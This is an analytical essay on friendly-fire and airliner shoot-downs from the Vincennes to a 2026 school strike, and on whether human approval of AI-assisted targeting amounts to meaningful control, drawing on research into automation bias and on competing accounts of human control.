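The investigation found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly toward a battle. It recommended showing altitude on the large screens, finding a way to make the transponder query follow its target, and studying the effects of stress. It also proposed warning Iran that no navy is "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight", and that American ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected this proposal because the matter was already going through the international civil aviation body. The idea was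 still sensible, because the two sides can agree on a movement that signals intent when a crew can't otherwise infer it from how an aircraft moves.

### When the equipment supplies the mistake

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 read its screen correctly. According to the Ministry of Defence, the radar symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the contact's transponder and got no reply. The contact met every criterion for a hostile missile, and the crew followed the rules for self-defense.

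The Tornado's transponder had a fault. The British investigators thought its power supply had probably failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit, so neither the airmen nor the battery knew about it. The battery's crew did check the machine's label, but their check could not distinguish an enemy from a friend with broken equipment. Their training covered threats in general and did not focus on false alarms.

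They also had a recent reason to trust the system. FlightGlobal reports that the same installation had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, and that its newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks when the Tornado appeared. The best evidence against the label was that the jet was following the published speeds and heights for a return to its base, but this evidence was not on the display.

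The second Patriot friendly-fire shoot-down of that war killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) and New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* both mention the case. Much less is publicly known about what the Patriot crew saw and believed in this shoot-down.

In Iran in 2020, the false information probably came from how someone had set up the equipment. Early on January 8, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then put its air defenses on their highest alert for a counterattack. About four hours later, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main airport. A missile unit west of the city shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard.

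The unit's crew had to align its launcher so that directions on the radar screen matched directions on the ground. Iran's final report put the alignment error at 105 degrees, and an earlier Iranian report, covered by DW, put it at 107. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concludes that an aircraft climbing away from the airport, southeast of the unit, would probably have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction an attack from Iraq would take. An Iranian general said the air defense network had already warned its units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night.

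The general also claimed that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but Iran's own timeline implies 43. The operator classified the airliner as a threat at 6:13:56. According to Iran, he tried to report it to a coordination center 23 seconds later, but the message never arrived. He fired 20 seconds after that, and again half a minute later. WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) recounts that Iranian procedure did not allow a unit to fire without an explicit order.

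Forty-three seconds is very little time to discover that a radar display points the wrong way, but people had much longer to find the error before the airliner took off. If the alignment went wrong when the unit moved at 4:54, as Iran claims, they had 78 minutes. Four other airliners left the airport in that time, and each would probably have appeared in the wrong place on the screen. The Canadian team thought the unit's commanders must have had several chances to notice.

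The Iranian military had also cleared Flight 752 to start its engines about 20 minutes before the shooting, so someone in the armed forces knew that an airliner was about to leave. The part of the Canadian analysis titled *Command and Control Failures* notes that Iran has not shown whether this information reached the missile unit.

Iranian investigators blamed the operator's chain of errors and left the wider military out of their inquiry. The Canadian team put more blame on the senior officials who placed missiles on high alert beside an airport and kept the airspace open. Both sides had a stake in the findings. Canada was seeking reparations and had no access to the site or the witnesses, while Iran had spent three days denying that a missile was involved. The launch times are better supported than the explanations, because security camera footage also shows two launches about 30 seconds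 apart.

### Losing track of friendly aircraft

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

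The Houthi movement in Yemen had been shooting at the Truman's group that night, after American strikes on its territory. People aboard the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the two jets appeared in the ship's system as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

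Several things that might have corrected them had failed. The network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. The system for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, and the sailors on watch did not know it.

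The crews that fired on the Tornado and the Super Hornets both treated the absence of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy. That inference works only if the aircraft's transponder and the receiver on the ground or ship are both working, and neither crew knew of the failure. An uncrewed vehicle that fires on anything it can't recognize as friendly would also depend on both devices working.

Time pressure doesn't explain why the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and people knew something was wrong before they understood what it was.

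The Navy's investigators held the Gettysburg's captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". Investigators in 1988 had called the Vincennes captain's decision prudent. Both captains had acted on a false picture that their teams failed to correct, but the investigators applied different tests. Those in 1988 judged the captain by what the crew had reported, while those in 2024 considered all the information available, including equipment faults that the captain could have learned about and guarded against. The newer test is stricter because it makes commanders responsible for knowing how reliable their picture is.

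The investigators also blamed the organization around the captain. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defense it ran. The fault in the identification system involved software used across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the Aegis combat system.

In a similar accident on March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, according to a US Central Command statement carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that Iranian pilots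 later claimed on state television that their own intrusion had caused the confusion. They had an obvious reason to take the credit. No official findings on the cause appear to have been released.

The number of aircraft is still informative. Kuwaiti forces hit three jets, and the Gettysburg fired at two and targeted a third. Such clusters would be rare if each identification were a separate judgment with a small chance of error. A crew with a mistaken picture of the situation will apply it to everything in view until somebody corrects it, and a computer with a false classification rule will do the same.

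### The argument from human error

People made the decision to fire in all four cases in the table. One could argue from this that people should be removed from the decision. The argument is that frightened, tired people misread good data, while a computer doesn't shout or distort the data to fit a story, so it would make fewer mistakes with the same data.

The Vincennes is the best evidence for this view. The investigators concluded that if the captain had relied only on the ship's computers, he might not have fired. But those computers tracked aircraft without identifying their type. Crowe noted that the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 report, and thought the crew would probably have treated it the same way.

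An automatic system's response would have depended on the rule it was given. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have spared Flight 655, although an attacker could exploit it by climbing and sending a civilian code. A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have led the system to destroy the airliner, possibly sooner than the captain did. He had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he waited until it was about ten miles away, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

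The other cases undermine the assumption that the data are good. The Patriot's own computer produced the false label. An automatic launcher outside Tehran would have had the same 105-degree error, and an automatic system aboard the Gettysburg would have had the same faulty identification system. However, a simple lock that prevented the operator from firing until headquarters released it might have saved Flight 752. That is a reason to let machines block shots, but it doesn't justify letting them choose targets.

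Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a similar line from personal experience. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position. Ramos authorized fire, it hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but that letting software make the decision would be a mistake. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter and sensors can easily tell objects apart. The shoot-downs suggest that this concession goes too far, because radar easily detected all of these aircraft but did not establish whose they were or what they were going to do.

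These accidents also don't justify blaming the machines and concluding that more human control is all we need. The operator outside Tehran had complete control of the weapon and fired without permission. The Vincennes crew had accurate numbers in front of them and still shot down an airliner. Removing the person from an engagement removes one source of error but also one chance to catch other errors, and we can't tell from accident reports which effect is larger.

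Accident files record mostly failures. At least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region around the Gulf in a single week of July 1988, and the ships there had challenged only two airliners in the month before Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down. Nine flights left Tehran safely on the night in 2020 when Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was shot down. When an operator distrusts a false alarm and holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. If crews caught 99 of every 100 false alarms, the files would contain only the hundredth and would make people look unreliable.

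A fair comparison would need to include successes as well, and to put people and computers in the same situations. The Vincennes investigators proposed that some target drones in live missile drills fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to others that behaved like attackers. A navy could meet both needs by running that drill with a crew in charge and again with a computer in charge, and counting the mock airliners each one shot down.

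## When a person's approval is a real decision

In a drill with mock airliners, a crew that launched every time the computer recommended it would shoot down as many airliners as the computer would alone. The navy could truthfully say that a person had approved every shot, but the sailor who pressed the button would have added only a short delay.

Approval is nominal when a person presses the button but could not have judged otherwise. Critics of military AI often call this rubber-stamping. It blurs the line between weapons with and without a human in the loop, because a weapon that waits for nominal approval will hit the same targets as one that doesn't wait. The 42 seconds in the strait, or the 10 seconds per drone, are therefore useful only if someone can use them to reach a different decision.

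### Five conditions

A person's approval is a real decision only if they have enough time, information about whether this target is the right one, the competence to interpret that information, and the authority to refuse. There must also be a real chance that this particular person, working that shift, would refuse a bad recommendation.

To make a real decision, an operator needs time, evidence to check the machine's conclusion against, the experience to interpret that evidence, the authority to refuse, and sustained attention. Any of these can be missing while the others are present. An operator ashore may have several minutes but see only a red symbol and the words "hostile, 94 percent", with nothing to check that conclusion against. Live video would help, but an operator who has never watched the local fishing crews won't know whether a sudden turn is strange. An operator who does know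 may have orders to approve anything above 90 percent. Even someone with the time, video, experience and authority may have stopped looking after approving 400 correct recommendations in a row.

The relevant information depends on the question. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, notes that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser on whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help the government needs. In the strait, the hard question is whether firing is worth a war, and a targeting display may contain nothing that helps answer it.

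The chance of refusing is the hardest condition to verify, because refusals should be rare when a system works well. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses those 20 and approves the other 980. Someone who refuses 20 at random also approves 980, but will usually stop none of the bad ones. An investigator therefore learns almost nothing from a 98 percent approval rate. To learn whether the reviewer is deciding, someone has to insert recommendations known to be wrong and count the refusals. This is easy in training but dangerous in combat, unless the software can intercept a mistaken approval before it reaches a weapon.

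### When silence means fire

A person on the loop may have the same screen, training and time to decide as a person in the loop, but can only veto a shot, so the weapon fires if the person is distracted or confused, or if the link is jammed.

Suppose an operator reviews the same 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and judges perfectly but fails to respond in time to one in ten. If the weapon needs approval to fire, it skips about 98 good targets and hits no wrong ones. If the operator can only veto, the weapon hits every good target and about two wrong ones. If a jammer cuts the link between operator and weapon, the weapon that needs approval does nothing, while the one that fires unless vetoed hits all 20 wrong targets.

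Giving a person a veto, rather than requiring approval for each shot, can still be better when failing to fire would do more harm than firing by mistake. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. By contrast, if an uncrewed patrol boat were destroyed while waiting for approval, its owners would lose only the boat.

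People may also feel less responsible for a shot they failed to stop than for one they approved. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. This leniency favors holding fire when a weapon needs approval to shoot, but it favors letting the machine shoot when the supervisor can only veto, because doing nothing then allows the shot.

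A supervisor with a veto also needs time to judge the target before the system fires. If the system announces a target and fires five seconds later, but the supervisor needs seven seconds to work out what is on the screen, the supervisor can't make an informed decision in time. The supervisor could stop every engagement first and look afterward, but then every shot would require approval again, and a commander who chose the veto system for its speed is unlikely to accept this for long.

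In an experiment published in 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had twelve people supervise one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The participants controlled the drones by hand, approved the software's proposals, or could only veto them. The software was always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for the others. Participants performed clearly better when they approved proposals than when they used manual control or the veto. The sample was very small, and the result may not hold for faster tasks, but it counts against the idea that asking for approval must make a team less effective.

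### Seconds to understand a scene

Some of the best measurements of how quickly people can take in an unfamiliar situation come from research on automated cars, because carmakers need to know how much warning to give a driver. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from the car. On average the drivers responded in a little under three seconds, but a driver can grab the wheel on noticing the alarm without yet understanding the situation.

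Lu, Coster and de Winter tried to measure understanding in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a view from above and judged how fast each was going relative to their own. Their grasp of the layout built up between roughly three and seven seconds, and stopped improving between seven and twelve. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver needs those speeds to predict where the other cars will be, so the participants took longer to gather the information for prediction than the information for locating the cars.

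In a driving-simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers who had five seconds to avoid an obstacle decided faster than those who had seven, but generally handled the situation worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a five-second minimum, which would fall in the middle of the period when Lu's participants were still working out where the cars were.

An operator who supervises several machines has to divide those seconds among them. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which they had to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. At 16, performance fell on three measures, and so did awareness of the situation. The researchers suggested that performance drops sharply once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

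This makes the earlier staffing estimate look optimistic. Seven operators who review 40 drones in a minute, at 10 seconds each, are busy 95 percent of the time. Keeping them below 70 percent would take ten operators. People can probably work at full capacity for a single minute, so the three extra operators matter most when attacks continue for hours.

### Trusting the machine too much

People may not check a machine's output even when they have enough time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it properly. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's bad advice. Extra seconds might help people who haven't looked at the evidence against the machine, but they do little for people who have seen it and defer anyway because they trust the machine more.

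In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. The gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had the aid noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. In later work, the same group found that pairs of people did no better than individuals. Requiring a second person to approve a target is therefore weak protection if both people are reading the same recommendation.

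Making the machine more accurate can increase the bias. Research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a wary reviewer catches 80, so 20 get through. Engineers then improve the system until it makes only 30. If the reviewer has relaxed and now catches only 5, 25 get through, and the more accurate system results in more wrong strikes.

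*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme, which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn considered the public a fair stand-in for soldiers because they saw no reason for the two groups to approach such a task differently.

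In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less likely to rely too much on the algorithm or to reject it without good reason. This weakens the earlier assumption that soldiers and civilians respond alike, and gives some reason to hope that training can help.

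Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't establish that training made the difference. The two groups answered roughly two or more years apart, while chatbots were becoming part of ordinary life, so the cadets may simply have had more practice with AI. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and they spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey with no lives at stake.

People can also distrust a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the Vincennes as an example, writing that the crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of an airliner. That overstates the case, since the ship's computers did not identify aircraft types.

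### From the laboratory to combat

The exact number of seconds does not carry over well from cars to weapons. Lu's participants were new to each traffic scene, whereas an operator who has been tracking a boat for an hour may need only a moment to notice that it has turned. But traffic follows rules, and none of the drivers in the clips was trying to deceive anyone. Locating the cars corresponds to locating the other boat. Judging whether its crew or its software is about to attack is much harder, and no driving study measures how long that takes. Seven seconds is best read as a rough minimum for someone new to a scene, not counting the time needed to judge intent.

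The findings on automation bias probably carry over better to combat, which may make the bias worse. Participants in a short experiment see machine errors fairly often, because researchers need enough of them to count. A fielded system may be wrong once in several hundred cases, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. A frightened operator may cling to the machine's answer or ignore it. Professional training should help, but the Patriot crews of 2003 were professionals whose training had taught them to trust the system.

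### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, is the largest public test of AI-assisted targeting so far. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). A single officer approving strikes at that rate would seem to have no time to think about them.

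Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each target. They may have had far longer, because targets struck on Saturday could have been approved earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set", Sentinel Assam reports. If the 20 teams had spent eight hours a day on the list for a month, each target could have had almost five hours. We therefore can't tell from the total of 1,000 whether the targets were reviewed carefully.

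Ukraine's Avengers system can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera video, which people then validate. The Cipher Brief asks when such validation stops being a real decision. At 12,000 a week, one person working around the clock would have about 50 seconds per target, and fifty analysts working 40 hours each would have ten minutes.

Better evidence comes from how the staff worked. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of one strike said that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and that before the attack on Iran the Maven Smart System condensed much of this work into several minutes. Preparing a list is a different step from approving a strike, so staff could have spent the saved hours on more careful review or on a longer list.

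Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 were probably not checking targets, but some would have been able to notice a mistake.

### The school in Minab

The strike that the Pentagon investigated took place on the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Human Rights Watch reports that Iranian authorities put the deaths at 175 or more. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that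 the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not legally binding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and one from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main military intelligence database. The site was still labeled a Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

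The public account of AI's part in this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as evidence that the intelligence was sound.

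No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised questions about the school.

No public account identifies who approved the target, how long that person spent on it or what the screen displayed, so outsiders can't say whether the approval was nominal. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school and whether a human had verified the target, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was unusually complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams'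 *Top House Dem Does Not 'Trust' Pentagon Answers on Iran School Massacre* (2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The findings were still unpublished when The Atlantic examined the war's secrecy in an article that Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي* relayed nine months into the war.

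On the evidence so far, the main problem with the approval was a lack of relevant information. Signs that the site was a school had existed for almost nine years, and a reviewer with half an hour and the same database entry might still have approved the strike. Haste probably contributed, because the officials said the demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalizing targets, and a person in a hurry is less likely to ask for a recent photograph.

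On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, an institute for innovative governance and a university ethics center. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not ensure control. One argued that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. This is right in general, and Minab illustrates it. But nobody from Central Command or Palantir testified, and the officials' account of the investigation appeared only days later. The hearing could show that approval might be nominal, but it included no direct evidence of how American officers had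 approved these targets.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about nominal approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a program called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, though they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied this account and said its analysts had to verify each target independently.

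Kahn and colleagues side with the military on how long reviews took, writing that the early reports of seconds-long reviews were likely incorrect. They also write that the use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that human commanders had accepted. Both claims appear in a footnote that rests on one newspaper investigation, so the review times are best treated as disputed.

If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check was a bigger problem than its length. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the program has pointed to a woman by mistake, but not that it has mistaken a male civilian for a militant, even if the check takes ten minutes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the main human decision when they chose how much uncertainty to accept, before any particular name appeared on a screen.

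### Making fast approval sound

A fast approval can still be a real decision. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed American fire commanders and found that they made most of their important decisions in under a minute. They usually recognized a familiar kind of fire and knew what to do without comparing options. A well-trained officer with a well-designed screen might approve or refuse a target in the same way. The West Point results are consistent with this possibility. The Vincennes investigators' proposal to put altitude on the large screens shows how a small change in a display can save a crew from searching for a number it needs.

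Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out two requirements for trusting it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The situation must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt feedback. Fire commanders get that feedback within minutes. Air defense crews can get it in simulators, at least for missiles, whose speed and path are fairly reliable cues. A staff officer who approves a strike on a building hundreds of miles away may never learn what was inside. Hardly anyone has practice at the first armed encounter between two countries at peace, so quick recognition deserves less trust there than in missile defense.

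Software can supply some of what the reviewer lacks. Summers argues that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. They would agree in advance which judgments stay human, and use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve the checking too. For a site like the one in Minab, a screen could show the date when someone last confirmed the building's use, next to a recent satellite image. A reviewer could check both in a few seconds.

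After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. Central Command staff had wrongly thought Maven already did this. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some inconsistencies. But it could also strengthen the staff's habit of relying on Maven, because an officer who sees no flag now has a better reason to assume that the target is sound. Central Command could test whether officers still look at the photographs by mixing a few known schools into a training list with their flags switched off.

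## What meaningful human control requires

An officer who has the time, evidence, experience, authority and attention to judge a target can make a real decision about it. Many weapons attack without anyone making such a decision. Most navies would say that they control their mines and automatic guns, even though a mine may explode months after the crew that laid it has left, and a ship's automatic gun picks its own targets once someone has switched it on.

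Meaningful human control is the contested standard that people must understand and influence an attack enough for it to be their decision. Part of the dispute is over what people must control. Suppose a brigade launches 20 munitions at an armored column. If people must control each shot, someone judges every vehicle before a munition dives at it. If they need only control the attack as a whole, a commander judges the column once and software divides the vehicles among the munitions. If they need only control the conditions of use, they decide in advance which kinds of vehicle the munitions may hit, where and for how long, and the munitions may then attack a column that nobody has seen.

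### Four accounts of control

Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 when it demanded "meaningful human control over individual attacks" in a paper on Britain's weapons policy. Its memo of that November, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, set out three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and why a specific object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Requiring a reason for each specific object comes close to requiring control over each shot.

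Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set a looser standard in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, which they wrote for the think tank CNAS in 2015. They started from weapons that armies already accept, and pointed out that soldiers have lacked a live view of where their weapons land since at least the catapult. Their version has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
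2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

One decision can cover a whole attack here, as long as the person who makes it knows enough to judge that attack lawful.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, addressed the more basic question of what makes an outcome somebody's doing at all. They drew on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on free will, who had argued that people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea into two conditions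 for machines, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use is in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

On this account, an operator adds no control by approving whatever appears on the screen, and a machine could in principle be under control without anyone watching it.

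The most practical account is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It treats control as a combination of limits. Armed forces can restrict the weapon's target types, area of operation and running time, and include a way to shut it down. They can restrict the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away with warnings and barriers. They can also have it supervised by people who are able to intervene. The right mix depends on the circumstances, so control comes in degrees. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) instead treats meaningful human control as one safeguard alongside design limits and oversight across a weapon's life. The difference is partly a matter of labels,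 but it affects whether a navy can claim to have human control because it has set a suitable limit on how long a weapon runs.

### The accounts applied to four weapons

The accounts give different verdicts on the same weapons. Four cases show this. The first is an anchored contact mine outside an enemy harbor in wartime. The second is a Phalanx gun in automatic mode during a missile attack. The third is a munition that looks for enemy radars, as Israel's Harpy does, and searches a square 20 km on each side for six hours. The fourth is one of the two patrol boats in the disputed strait, programmed to fire by itself if the other boat keeps coming and ignores a radio warning. The verdicts below come from applying each account's conditions to these cases, not all of which its authors discussed.

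| Weapon | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Tracking and tracing | SIPRI and the Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine | Fails | Can pass | Fails tracking | Weak without a timer and warnings |
| Ship's gun | Passes if the whole raid is one attack | Passes | Mostly passes | Passes |
| Six-hour munition | Fails | Depends on what the launching officer knows | Doubtful | Passes only in a small, empty area |
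| Patrol boat | Fails | Fails | Fails tracking | Can pass |

The crew that lays the mine acts deliberately but knows nothing about the ship that will hit it. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions may still be met if the navy knows that only warships use that channel. Tracking fails because the mine responds to any hull. It would sink a hospital ship, or a warship on the day after a ceasefire, although the navy has good reason to spare both. States have long addressed this problem by regulating how mines are used. The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their users lose control of them, and requires navies to announce danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

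The ship's gun does better because its simple checks on speed and path closely match the crew's reason for firing, which is to shoot at missiles. But it can still fire at something that only resembles a missile on radar. In February 1991, a Phalanx in an automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse radars, and four of its rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri.

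For the six-hour munition, the problem is that information goes stale. A car at 50 km/h crosses the 20 km square in 24 minutes, so the traffic could turn over 15 times during the search. The officer who launched it can't know who is parked beside a radar in the fifth hour. (Whether a decision at launch is ever enough is a larger question about authority given in advance.)

The patrol boat could meet all the limits in the SIPRI and Red Cross scheme and still start a war. Its target is an uncrewed military boat on open water with no civilians nearby, and an operator ashore may be watching with an off switch. The scheme's limits on target and place mainly protect people from the weapon's physical effects, and here the physical effect is the sinking of one uncrewed boat. The patrol boat fails Horowitz and Scharre's second component, because in peacetime the shot's lawfulness depends on whether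 the other boat is attacking, and nobody knew whether it would be when they wrote the rule. It also fails the tracking condition, because it responds to distance and silence, whereas its government wants to fire only at a real attacker, and perhaps not even then if the two foreign ministers are on the phone.

Article 36 and CNAS also disagree about what a weapon's long use shows. Horowitz and Scharre's approach suggests that a standard is too high if it condemns sea mines and homing munitions that navies have used for decades. A campaigner can reply that the weapons may be the problem. More than 150 states have banned anti-personnel land mines, which armies also used for decades, because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. The reply is a good one, because long use shows that armies find a weapon useful, and perhaps that they can limit its harm, but not that anybody controls what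 it hits.

### Whether control takes a minimum time

None of the four accounts gives a number of seconds. Some of them imply one once the facts of an engagement are filled in.

Article 36 demands information about each object, so a human needs at least enough time to take that information in. If the driving studies are a guide, someone new to the scene would need roughly seven seconds, plus time to judge intent. For Horowitz and Scharre, the informed decision can come before launch, so an officer might spend an hour on it and no time on the individual shot. The tracking condition requires no human time during the engagement, because a good enough machine could respond to the right reasons in a millisecond. Few people think such a machine exists for judging hostile intent, but the tracking condition does not rule it out.

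Supervision needs a minimum time. If the patrol boat's link takes 20 seconds in all and the operator needs 15 to judge the scene, the boat must wait at least 35 seconds between alerting the operator and firing. A weapon that can't wait that long is unsupervised for that shot, even if its makers call it supervised. Under the SIPRI and Red Cross scheme, tighter limits on targets and surroundings would then have to compensate, as they do for a ship's gun.

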